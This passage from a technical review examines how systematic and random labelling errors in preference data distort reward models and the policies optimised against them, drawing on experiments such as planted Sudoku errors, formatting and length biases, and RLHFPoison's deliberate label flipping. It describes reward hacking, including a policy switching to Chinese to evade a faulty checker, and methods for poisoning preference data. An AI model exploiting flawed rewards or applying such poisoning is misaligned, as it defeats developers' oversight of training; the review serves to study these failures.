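Length is a likely violation, because a summary can become too long to be a good summary. The extent of the violation depends on λ. Suppose the starting model's summaries vary in length along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 tokens, and each extra token adds 0.02 points to the reward. According to the formula, optimising the reward then raises the average length by 0.02 × 10² / λ tokens, which is 10 tokens at λ = 0.2 and 100 tokens at λ = 0.02. An increase of 100 tokens is ten standard deviations, so the reward model would be scoring summaries unlike any it had seen in training.

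### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling has an exact formula too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two outputs have the same score, the chance of returning output y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the chance that a fresh sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. If outputs with a feature always score highest, the procedure returns one of them unless all N samples lack the feature. The chance of getting the feature is then

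1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a feature in 5% of outputs, this is 19% with N = 4, 56% with N = 16 and 96% with N = 64.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a bonus of 0.1 points has the same effect as a bonus of 10 if either is enough to rank a response with the feature first. Usually, the scores of responses with and without the feature overlap. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward gap is 0.8, best-of-16 returns a response with the feature about 15% of the time.

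Best-of-N can make a feature at most N times as common. Best-of-16 can raise a feature from 0.1% of outputs to at most 1.6%, whereas the KL-penalised optimum with a gap of 0.8 and λ = 0.1 would raise it to 75%. Best-of-N's KL divergence from the starting model is also small. Many papers give it as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which Beirami and colleagues prove is only an upper bound. For N = 16 the bound is 1.84, so a low KL divergence is no evidence that a spurious feature has stayed rare.

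Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change. They used public reward models to score responses that agreed with a user's mistake and responses that corrected it, then divided the prompts by which kind scored higher on average. As N increased, best-of-N sampling from a separate model produced more agreement on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less on the others. This result supports the predicted direction but does not check the size of the effect.

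### Unseen features and extreme scores

The exponential formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a feature that the starting model never produces keeps a probability of zero however much the reward favours it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the starting model gives one of two outputs a probability of 0 or 1.

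Language models give almost every text some probability, so the exact solution can amplify even a very rare feature, but reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the policy has sampled. For example, the rare phrase that appeared in five mislabelled pairs gained a bonus of 4 points. If it occurs in one output in 100,000, the exact solution at λ = 0.2 multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and puts it in 99.98% of outputs. But a training run that sampled 20,000 outputs would have about an 18% chance of producing the phrase at least once at its starting frequency. The formula is a better guide for features that already turn up regularly, such as length or copying, than for very rare ones.

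Average scores can also wrongly predict whether a feature becomes more or less common, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every short summary scores 1, while long summaries score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Long summaries then average only 0.03. If half of the starting model's summaries are long, the share falls to 30% at λ = 1, as expected from the averages, but rises to 99.5% at λ = 0.2 because the policy concentrates on the few long summaries that score 3. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind to show that the direction of change can depend on λ.

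The reversal can happen at ordinary optimisation strengths. In the earlier example of long texts that were mostly good but sometimes very repetitive, the average reward gap was −0.09. Yet the exact solution makes long texts more common at any λ below about 10, and typical values are far lower.

Kwa and colleagues study a more extreme possibility, heavy-tailed scores, in which very high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose an output that scores 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion probability under the starting model. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds one point to the average reward but only 0.013 to the KL divergence. They prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful.

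The two public reward models they examined did not appear to behave this way. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a direct search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 points to the average reward. Wrong labels seem more likely to lead to bad outputs through modest bonuses on common features than through isolated, enormous scores.

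### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Because held-out labels usually share the errors of the training labels, a biased reward model can even have higher pairwise accuracy than an unbiased one. In the earlier example, 5% of summaries contain the phrase. If all the summaries are equally good, 9.5% of random pairs have the phrase in exactly one summary, and annotators choose that summary 69% of the time. A reward model with the bonus agrees with 69% of those labels, while a model without it agrees with 50%. The biased model's overall accuracy is therefore 1.8 percentage points higher, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy would pick it.

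Testing the reward model against correct labels would reveal little of the error, because so few pairs are affected. Suppose the summaries now differ in quality, and the bonus ranks the worse summary higher in a fifth of the pairs where only one has the phrase. Accuracy then falls by 1.9 percentage points. If the reward is wrong by 0.8 points on summaries with the phrase and correct on the rest, its mean squared error is 0.03 over the starting model's outputs. Once the phrase has spread to 74% of outputs, the error is 0.47.

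Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit of this kind. They measure how far a better target policy is from the starting model by C, the average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the target policy's outputs. If the reward model has mean squared error ε² on the starting model's outputs, every selection method has cases where it falls short of the target by at least ¼√(C · ε²) in true reward. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25, although the typical error on the starting model's outputs is 0.1. They also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, the reward model's scores kept rising with N after the share of correct answers had begun to fall.

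Testing the reward model on pairs of summaries from the trained policy can also miss the bonus. If 99% of the policy's summaries contain the phrase, both summaries in nearly every pair contain it, and the bonus cancels out of the margin. Only about 2% of pairs would have the phrase in just one summary. Pairing each new summary with one from the starting model would raise that figure to 94%, but the test would still need correct labels to detect the bonus.

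Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the gold reward its policy gained was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. However, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the results better when the test pairs included outputs that the gold model ranked highly, which are closer to what a strongly optimised policy produces.

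Those correlations may be weaker for human data, because Wen and colleagues measured accuracy against the gold model itself, so their test labels contained no errors. Human evaluation of the finished policy may not solve the problem either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such evaluation relies on human approval, as the training did, so the two are likely to fail together. Hurried annotators who preferred longer summaries in the training pairs would probably also approve of a policy that had learned to write them.

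## Experiments that plant systematic labelling errors

Researchers can test most clearly whether wrong labels can ruin a generator when they plant the errors themselves and can check every output. Pang and colleagues did this with Sudoku. A completed 9 × 9 grid is valid if no digit from 1 to 9 repeats in any row, column or 3 × 3 block. The researchers wrote each grid row by row as a sequence of 81 digits. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 digits of a valid grid and has to write the rest so that the whole grid is valid.

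### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

The reward model was a small classifier that estimates the probability that a grid is valid. Its training data had 500,000 examples labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these 500 were the only examples in the data that ended in 7. The correctly labelled invalid examples were 300,000 valid grids with two cells swapped, 100,000 with cells missing, and 100,000 random grids.

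The classifier agreed with 99.3% of the held-out labels, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers sampled. A held-out set of 50,000 examples would contain only about 25 such grids, and these were also wrongly labelled valid, so accepting them counted as correct. The classifier still rejected all 1,000 sampled grids that ended in 7 but were too short.

A generator trained only to imitate the 500,000 examples labelled valid, errors included, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Under reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as reward, the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training, although the average reward rose above 0.8, which suggests that more than 80% were valid. About 85% of outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference completions. A second run with a variant of the training algorithm gave similar results.

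By the reweighting formula, a rise from 0.1% to 85% requires a reward gap of about 8.6λ, or only 0.09 points at λ = 0.01. Pang and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and kept the value that gave the highest reward, because they wanted to demonstrate the problem. They acknowledge that a larger penalty might have produced more valid grids.

Sudoku also makes the damage look worse than it might be in ordinary text. The first 80 digits of a valid grid determine the last one, so changing that digit to 7 always breaks the grid. A stock phrase at the end of a good summary would do less harm. The share of outputs ending in 7 is therefore a better guide than the share of invalid grids to what might happen with text.

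### Why so few errors are enough

The 500 errors had such a large effect because every training grid that ended in 7 had the label "valid". The classifier could therefore fit all of these grids by accepting any full-length grid with that ending.

A simple calculation, which is not a result from the paper, shows how much correct labels would help. Suppose the data also contained n invalid grids ending in 7 with the correct label, and the classifier could not tell them from the mislabelled ones. The best-fitting score for such a grid would be

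500 / (500 + n).

The score is 1 when n = 0, 0.5 when n = 500, and 0.1 when n = 4,500. If valid grids score 1 and other invalid grids score 0, the imitation-trained generator averages about 0.75. About 170 correct labels would lower the score for an invalid grid ending in 7 to that level. Ending a grid in 7 could still raise the generator's average score on puzzles with few given digits, where it probably succeeds less often.

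The same 500 errors would matter far less in a dataset where all nine final digits were equally common. About 55,600 correctly labelled valid grids and 55,600 correctly labelled invalid ones would end in 7. With the errors added, 50.2% of grids ending in 7 would be labelled "valid", so the ending would tell a model almost nothing about the label.

Image classifiers can learn a spurious pattern from even fewer examples when no other examples contradict it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. They counted how many test images became noticeably more likely to receive that class label when the pattern was added. With a pattern of strong random noise, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on ordinary test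 images hardly changed. The altered images had correct labels, so networks can learn rare patterns this easily even without labelling errors.

Pang and colleagues did not vary the number of errors, so their experiment doesn't show how the failure grows with the error rate. For language models, *PoisonBench* (2024) reports a strong log-linear relationship between the share of planted preference data and how often the model produces the planted content. Real errors are less consistent than the planted ones. An annotator who likes long summaries will still sometimes mark a long summary as worse, and other annotators will do so more often.

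### The same failure without wrong labels

Pang and colleagues ran two other versions of the experiment in which every label was correct.

In one experiment, the classifier learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. Nine random digits are all different only about once in 1,000 tries, so nearly every invalid grid had a repeat among its last nine digits. Checking those digits for repeats was almost enough to classify the training data. During the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator produced about 133,000 outputs without such a repeat. These earned rewards of 0.98 or more on average, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

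Outputs with a repeat still scored 0.67 on average, which the shortcut alone does not explain. The generator's near misses probably looked unlike the random grids in the training data, so poor coverage may also have contributed to this failure.

In the other version, all 400,000 training grids ended in 1. The classifier accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. Its training data did not determine how it should score grids that ended in other digits.

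| Training data | Wrong labels | Classifier accuracy | Average reward | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mislabelled grids end in 7 | 500 of 1,000,000 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Invalid grids almost always repeat a late digit | None | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | None | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

The reward and valid-output figures in the middle row cover the first 1,500 steps. All three generators earned high rewards for mostly invalid grids, so this symptom doesn't show that label noise is the cause. The most accurate classifier led to the lowest share of valid outputs, but the versions differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

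The version that restricted grids to a final 1 also raises a doubt about the main experiment. If Pang and colleagues had removed the 500 mislabelled grids, no training grid would have ended in 7, and the classifier might have accepted many such grids anyway. They do not report a run with those grids removed or correctly labelled. The errors probably made the classifier accept grids ending in 7 more consistently, but the experiment does not establish how much of the failure they caused.

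### Planted preferences in language models

Experiments on chat models are closer to practice because they use preference pairs and ordinary text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied bold type and bulleted lists. They started with preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored model responses, and removed every example that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in that format, and labelled the formatted response as better.

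If the format doesn't help the reader, the two responses are equally good, and always choosing the formatted one is a systematic error. The researchers measured the effect by giving each reward model 200 new pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted response about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
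| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

If these shares refer to the 71,600 pairs the researchers started with, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. With 200 test pairs, chance could explain the first small rise for bold, but not the rise to 88% or the jump for lists. Most of the effect for lists appeared at the smallest share, while the preference for bold grew most between 0.35% and 0.70%.

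As in the Sudoku experiment, the researchers had removed the examples that might have contradicted the planted ones. An ordinary dataset contains comparisons that the formatted response lost, so the same number of biased labels would probably have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. The policies used more bold type and lists after training with any of the reward models, including one trained without planted pairs, so the planted labels cannot account for the whole increase. Training methods that repeatedly scored the policy's newest outputs increased these formats more than a single round of training on a fixed set of outputs did. One round of the repeated method, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as the single-round method did with 60,000, and further rounds added more.

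Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, left the contradicting labels in place. To study deliberate sabotage by annotators, they took preference pairs labelled for harmlessness and flipped 5% of the labels in favour of longer replies. In one condition they chose the pairs to flip at random from those that the shorter reply had won. In another they chose pairs that were close in quality but very different in length. A hurried annotator might be most likely to pick the longer reply on such pairs, although a real annotator would not select them so precisely.

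| | Clean labels | Random choice of pairs | Close pairs, large length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on harmlessness | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Test pairs where the longer reply scores higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the policy's replies, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Harmful replies | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Replies became 16% longer in one condition and 36% longer in the other. In the condition with random choice, the share of harmful replies also nearly doubled. The reward model's accuracy barely changed in either condition, falling by less than 0.1 points with random choice, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increases in length and harmful replies.

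The effect on length is much smaller than the effect in the Sudoku experiment, although the share of wrong labels was 100 times as large. Many correct labels still favoured shorter replies, which limited the reward for length. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped 5% of labels in favour of replies with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's replies rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. If exclamation marks were rare in the training pairs, as they were in the original policy's replies, few correct labels would have offset the planted ones.

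### Errors that depend on a feature without favouring it

Some experiments make the chance of an error depend on the text but do not push the labels towards a particular feature. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) computed a flip probability for each pair from its length, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text) and reward margin. They flipped every label whose probability was above 0.8. The formula uses the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so the flip probability does not depend on which response is longer. If the longer response had won 70% of the flipped pairs, it would win 30% after the flips, and the model could learn to penalise length.

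Xu and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO and tested it on clean labels. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 68.2% with no planted flips to 58.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 51.9% with 40% flipped, which is close to guessing. But accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the generated text. Even with 40% flipped, a language model judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 67% without flips. On a second dataset, where winners and losers were easier to tell apart, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate fell from 87% to 34%. The experiments did not measure whether the model had come to rely on length, so they show that text-dependent errors cause damage, but not that a spurious feature is responsible.

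The same limitation applies to Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots to walk or run, using a reward model that learned from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program labelled each pair correctly, and the researchers then introduced errors in 10% to 40% of the labels. Depending on the condition, the errors struck

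- all pairs with equal probability;
- pairs with similar movements;
- pairs that differed in how forcefully the robot moved its joints;
- pairs to which the current reward model gave nearly equal scores;
- pairs that combined similar movements with nearly equal scores.

The experiments also included other combinations, another similarity measure, and errors designed to evade detection. The main training method, RIME, is designed to filter out wrong labels by checking for disagreements with the reward model's predictions. The table gives the average return, a measure of how well the robot performed the task, when 30% of the labels were wrong.

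| Where the errors occur | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All four kinds of feature-dependent error in the table did less damage than uniform errors for the Walker robot and more damage for the other two robots. Across eight kinds of feature-dependent error and all three robots, the average return was lower than with uniform errors in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each average comes from only five runs, and returns often varied by more than 100 points between runs, so many of the differences could be due to chance. For one combined type of error, the researchers tried several settings and chose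 which one to report for each robot and error rate, which may have exaggerated its effect.

Wrong labels on pairs with nearly equal scores are hard to detect with RIME, because the reward model makes no confident prediction that they could contradict. Methods without a filter often did better. RIME did not rank first in 94% of comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

Li and colleagues also replaced the program with models that label pairs of images. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, a model with 7 billion parameters got 45.8% of its labels wrong, but mostly on pairs of nearly identical images. The agent trained on these labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of random errors. A model with 32 billion parameters got only 7% wrong, but the agent trained on its labels did worse than the one trained with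 random errors, with a return of −158 compared with −22. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, so this reversal may be due to chance.

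## Experiments that flip preference labels at random

Planted errors that favour one feature can teach a reward model to reward that feature. Random flips should only weaken the rewards, at least if labels are unlimited and the reward model can fit them exactly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests what happens with real networks. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 preference pairs from conversations with an AI assistant. Wu swapped winner and loser in up to half of the pairs, the point at which the labels become completely random, and trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

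### Accuracy and reward margin

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy, smaller model | Pearson correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward margin shrank much sooner. In Wu's fitted curves, it halves at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the margins shrink.

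If a reward model fits its labels exactly, flipping 25% of them at random halves a very small margin. For a pair on which careful annotators agree 90% of the time, the margin halves at a flip rate of 19%. Every margin should have halved by 25%. The larger model's margin halved at 32.6%, later than the theory predicts, and the smaller model's halved rather early, at 16.3%. Wu trained both models for a single pass through the data, which may not have been enough for them to fit the share of labels favoring each response. The halving points probably depend on the training as well as the noise. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate.

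Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the labels were wrong before any were swapped. If so, swapping 30% of all the labels at random brings the share of wrong labels to about 35%.

The noise mostly made the smaller model less confident. The share of test pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero as the swap rate rose to 50%, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not increase. Systematic errors strong enough to reverse the reward on many pairs would have produced more confident mistakes.

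### Flips on close pairs and on clear ones

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the highest reward margins or those with the lowest. Swapping the low-margin pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while swapping the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. After the low-margin swap, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on unswapped labels, compared with 23% after the high-margin swap and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

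Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns, which is hard to reconcile with the loss. Suppose 30 pairs have a quality difference of 3, 40 have a difference of 1, and 30 have a difference of 0.2. Winners then exceed losers in quality by a total of 136. Swapping the labels on the closest 30 pairs lowers this total to 124, but swapping them on the clearest 30 lowers it to −44, and a simple model would then learn to prefer the worse text.

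Wu describes the two groups only by their margins and doesn't say how the sorting treated pairs on which the model and the annotators disagreed, which could matter. If the sorting counted the margins of those pairs as negative, the lowest 30% would consist largely of such disagreements. But swapping their labels would bring the training data closer to the first model's rankings, so this doesn't explain the damage either. The result needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which pairs to check.

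An annotator who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right. Wu instead reversed every label in the low-margin group, which would be unusual for an annotator, and a reward model can learn from consistent reversals.

### Selecting outputs with a noisy reward model

To see how noise affects the generated text, Wu sampled 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the best of N responses, with N between 1 and 64, and a model trained on the unswapped labels scored the selection. The gain from selection fell from 0.335 points with unswapped labels to about zero with coin-toss labels. The 0.335 figure overstates the gain, because a model trained on the unswapped labels both selected and scored the responses.

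In best-of-N sampling, the score each reward model gave its selected output rose with N, even when the model had been trained on entirely random labels. This is because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure. A rising reward as N grows is therefore no evidence that the outputs are getting better.

The judge also slightly favoured longer responses. If a noisy reward model chose responses that were too long, the judge might not have penalised them enough. Wu did not train a policy on the noisy rewards, so the experiment can't show how far reinforcement learning would have lengthened the responses.

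### A length preference that the labels did not teach

The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the swap rate rose from 0% to 30%. Wu's main text also compares the 0.16 with 0.39 at a 50% swap rate, but the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, while the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. The Pearson correlation at 50% is 0.15, slightly below its value at 0%. According to Wu's appendix, the Spearman correlation was highest at 50%, so the scores did become more closely ordered by length. That increase could be smaller or larger than the main text implies, depending on the clean model's Spearman correlation.

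Wu attributes the low Pearson correlation to scores being compressed towards zero. Compression alone cannot be the reason, since dividing every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. A curved relationship could explain it, for instance if scores rise with length among short texts and then level off.

When 50% of the labels are flipped, a length preference cannot come from the labels and must come from the network itself. With 160,800 randomly labelled pairs, the longer text would usually win between 49.75% and 50.25% of them, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.01. The new final layer takes as input values computed by the pretrained language model, and these may vary with the length of the text. If the final layer's random starting weights were responsible, some training runs should produce a preference for longer texts and others for shorter ones, so comparing individual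 runs would help to locate the cause.

At lower swap rates, the labels may also contribute to the length preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data already lean slightly towards longer texts. But random swaps shrink a length reward learned from the labels along with the reward for quality, so if all of the length preference came from the labels, the correlation between length and score would stay roughly constant as the swap rate rose.

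A preference for length that the labels don't affect would behave differently. Suppose the scores of the model trained on unswapped labels have a standard deviation of 1, and a component that depends only on length contributes a standard deviation of 0.16. If random swaps shrink everything else by the factor 1 − 2ε, the correlation with length rises to 0.20, 0.26 and 0.38 at swap rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation Wu reports is slightly higher than this at 10% and lower at 20% and 30%. The rise to 0.29 therefore does not require a stronger preference for length, because the same small preference makes up a larger share of the score once the reward for quality has shrunk.

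When developers rescale noisy rewards to their former spread, or lower λ to compensate for the small margins, they also magnify the length component.

Wu measured the correlation across 17,104 responses pooled from many different prompts, which further complicates its interpretation. Because the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only differences within a pair, a model could give high scores to both responses in conversations where responses tend to be long. This would raise the pooled correlation without favouring the longer response in any pair. It would not affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

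Some of the inherited preference does seem to affect which response in a pair ranks higher. The smaller model trained on coin-toss labels ranked 44% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels, whereas two unrelated models would be expected to differ on 50%. A shared length preference may explain some of this extra agreement, but any other tendency of the pretrained network they share could produce the same result.

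### Ratings replaced or shifted at random

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested noise in graded preferences. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally good. The researchers trained a reward model, based on a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict these ratings. The reward model also learned thresholds that determine which reward margins correspond to each rating.

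They corrupted the ratings in two ways. One replaced a rating with a random level from the scale, and the other moved it one level up or down with equal probability. The table gives the average accuracy on the test pairs in RewardBench and a measure of stylistic preference, explained below.

| Ratings changed | Accuracy after one-level shifts | Accuracy after random replacement | More elaborate answer scores higher, after random replacement |
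|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 72% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 71% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 77% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 68% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 59% |

Replacing ratings with random ones is milder than flipping the same fraction of labels, because a random rating still favours the right response nearly half the time. Replacing half of the ratings removes half of the average signal, the same loss as flipping a quarter of the labels.

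Shifts had almost no effect, even when they changed every rating. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, but it never reverses the preference. This explains the small effect more simply than Afsharrad and colleagues do when they credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the noise. They call the noise "systematic", but it has no consistent direction and does not depend on the text, so it is random noise in the terminology used here.

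Suppose instead that every rating moved one level in favour of the response shown first. If the order is random, this would also do little harm, because the reward model scores each response separately and its input does not include the order in which the annotator saw them. A one-level shift in favour of the longer response would do more harm, because all ties would become slight wins for the longer response, and the reward model could fit them by adding a bonus for length.

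The same distinction matters when a program instead of a person supplies the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such programs, reports that systematic errors behave much like noise if the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one case, programming tests that let some wrong answers pass raised the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. In another, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to avoid the error by answering in Chinese.

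The last column of the table tests whether random noise makes a reward model rely more on style. It combines scores that Afsharrad and colleagues report for RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good and bad answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The worse answer is more elaborate in "hard" pairs, and the better answer is more elaborate in "easy" pairs. Averaging the accuracy on easy pairs with the error rate on hard pairs gives the share of these pairs in which the more elaborate answer scores higher.

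This share does not rise steadily with noise. The increase from 72% on clean data to 77% when half the ratings are replaced is probably not meaningful, since the paper's main results imply 66% for the same method and clean data. With entirely random ratings, the share falls to 59%, which is still above one half, as one would expect if the pretrained network contributes a mild preference for elaborate text. But most of the clean model's stylistic preference depended on the ratings and faded as the researchers randomized them.

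### Does the kind of noise matter?

In an earlier study, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compared kinds of noise. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue responses. They corrupted the labels at different rates and trained a generator with 770 million parameters on them by DPO. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained generator's output was better than the original's.

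Gao and colleagues found that each additional error did more harm when the noise rate was already high. Below a noise rate of 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were entirely random.

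The researchers compared uniform random flips with two other kinds of noise. One is the Bradley–Terry style of error described earlier, in which a larger γ means more mistakes. The other adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and labels the output with the higher total as preferred. All three did about the same harm at the same noise rate, so the researchers concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise and not its type.

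The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. None of the three kinds of noise depends on any feature of the text except its gold score. The normally distributed errors are meant to imitate the mistakes of an imperfect reward model, but they are independent across outputs. A real reward model that overrates long texts would make the same mistake on many of them, and the generator could exploit it.

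Bradley–Terry noise does limited damage because, with unlimited labels, training recovers the gold scores divided by γ. For summaries, a noise rate of 45% requires γ = 8, and the researchers trained with a KL weight of 0.5. The best policy is therefore the same as with clean gold scores and a KL weight of 4. It moves only slightly away from the starting generator, but towards better summaries, which fits a win rate above 50%.

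Even at γ = 1, where the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the labels would contradict the gold model on 20% to 25% of the summary pairs and nearly 30% of the dialogue pairs. Much of what counts as noise in this study is therefore variation that the training loss already accounts for.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random flips with flips chosen by length so that the labels favoured shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. The table gives the accuracy of standard DPO, which is the share of test pairs in which the trained policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response.

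| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that favour shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels in favour of shorter responses did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The type of noise mattered here, although Gao and colleagues concluded from a narrower set of types that it did not.

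The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels in favour of longer replies, their reward model lost less than one point of accuracy. The effect may be larger for DPO than for a separate reward model, because DPO's implied reward adds up over all the tokens in a response and so is sensitive to length. Accuracy in the length-dependent condition rose between 10% and 20% noise before falling again, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues measured accuracy in this experiment but did not measure whether the trained policy wrote shorter responses.

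### Small errors with many irrelevant features

The calculations for unlimited data do not show whether random errors make a network more likely to learn to rely on a spurious feature when the data are limited. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated robots. A program used the true reward to compare recordings of robot movements. A neural network learned a reward from those comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximise it.

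The method failed even with correct labels. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. Faster rotation had correlated slightly with the true reward in the training recordings, and the learned reward kept rising at speeds far beyond any in those recordings. In a task where a robot feeds a person, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

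Tien and colleagues then introduced four imperfections, one at a time. Their simulated annotators

- gave the wrong label in 10% of comparisons, at random;
- made Bradley–Terry errors, mostly on close pairs;
- gave less weight to the earlier parts of a recording;
- skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor.

Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. Accuracy was at least as high with Bradley–Terry errors or skipped pairs as with perfect labels. The Bradley–Terry errors affected fewer than 3% of the labels in the datasets with reported error rates.

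To see whether spurious features were involved, the researchers removed measurements that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles, from the reward model's input. These measurements are called distractors. In the feeding task, the researchers used a form of KL divergence to estimate how far the trained robot's behaviour had moved from the recordings.

| Reward model's input | Perfect labels | Bradley–Terry errors |
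|---|---|---|
| With distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |

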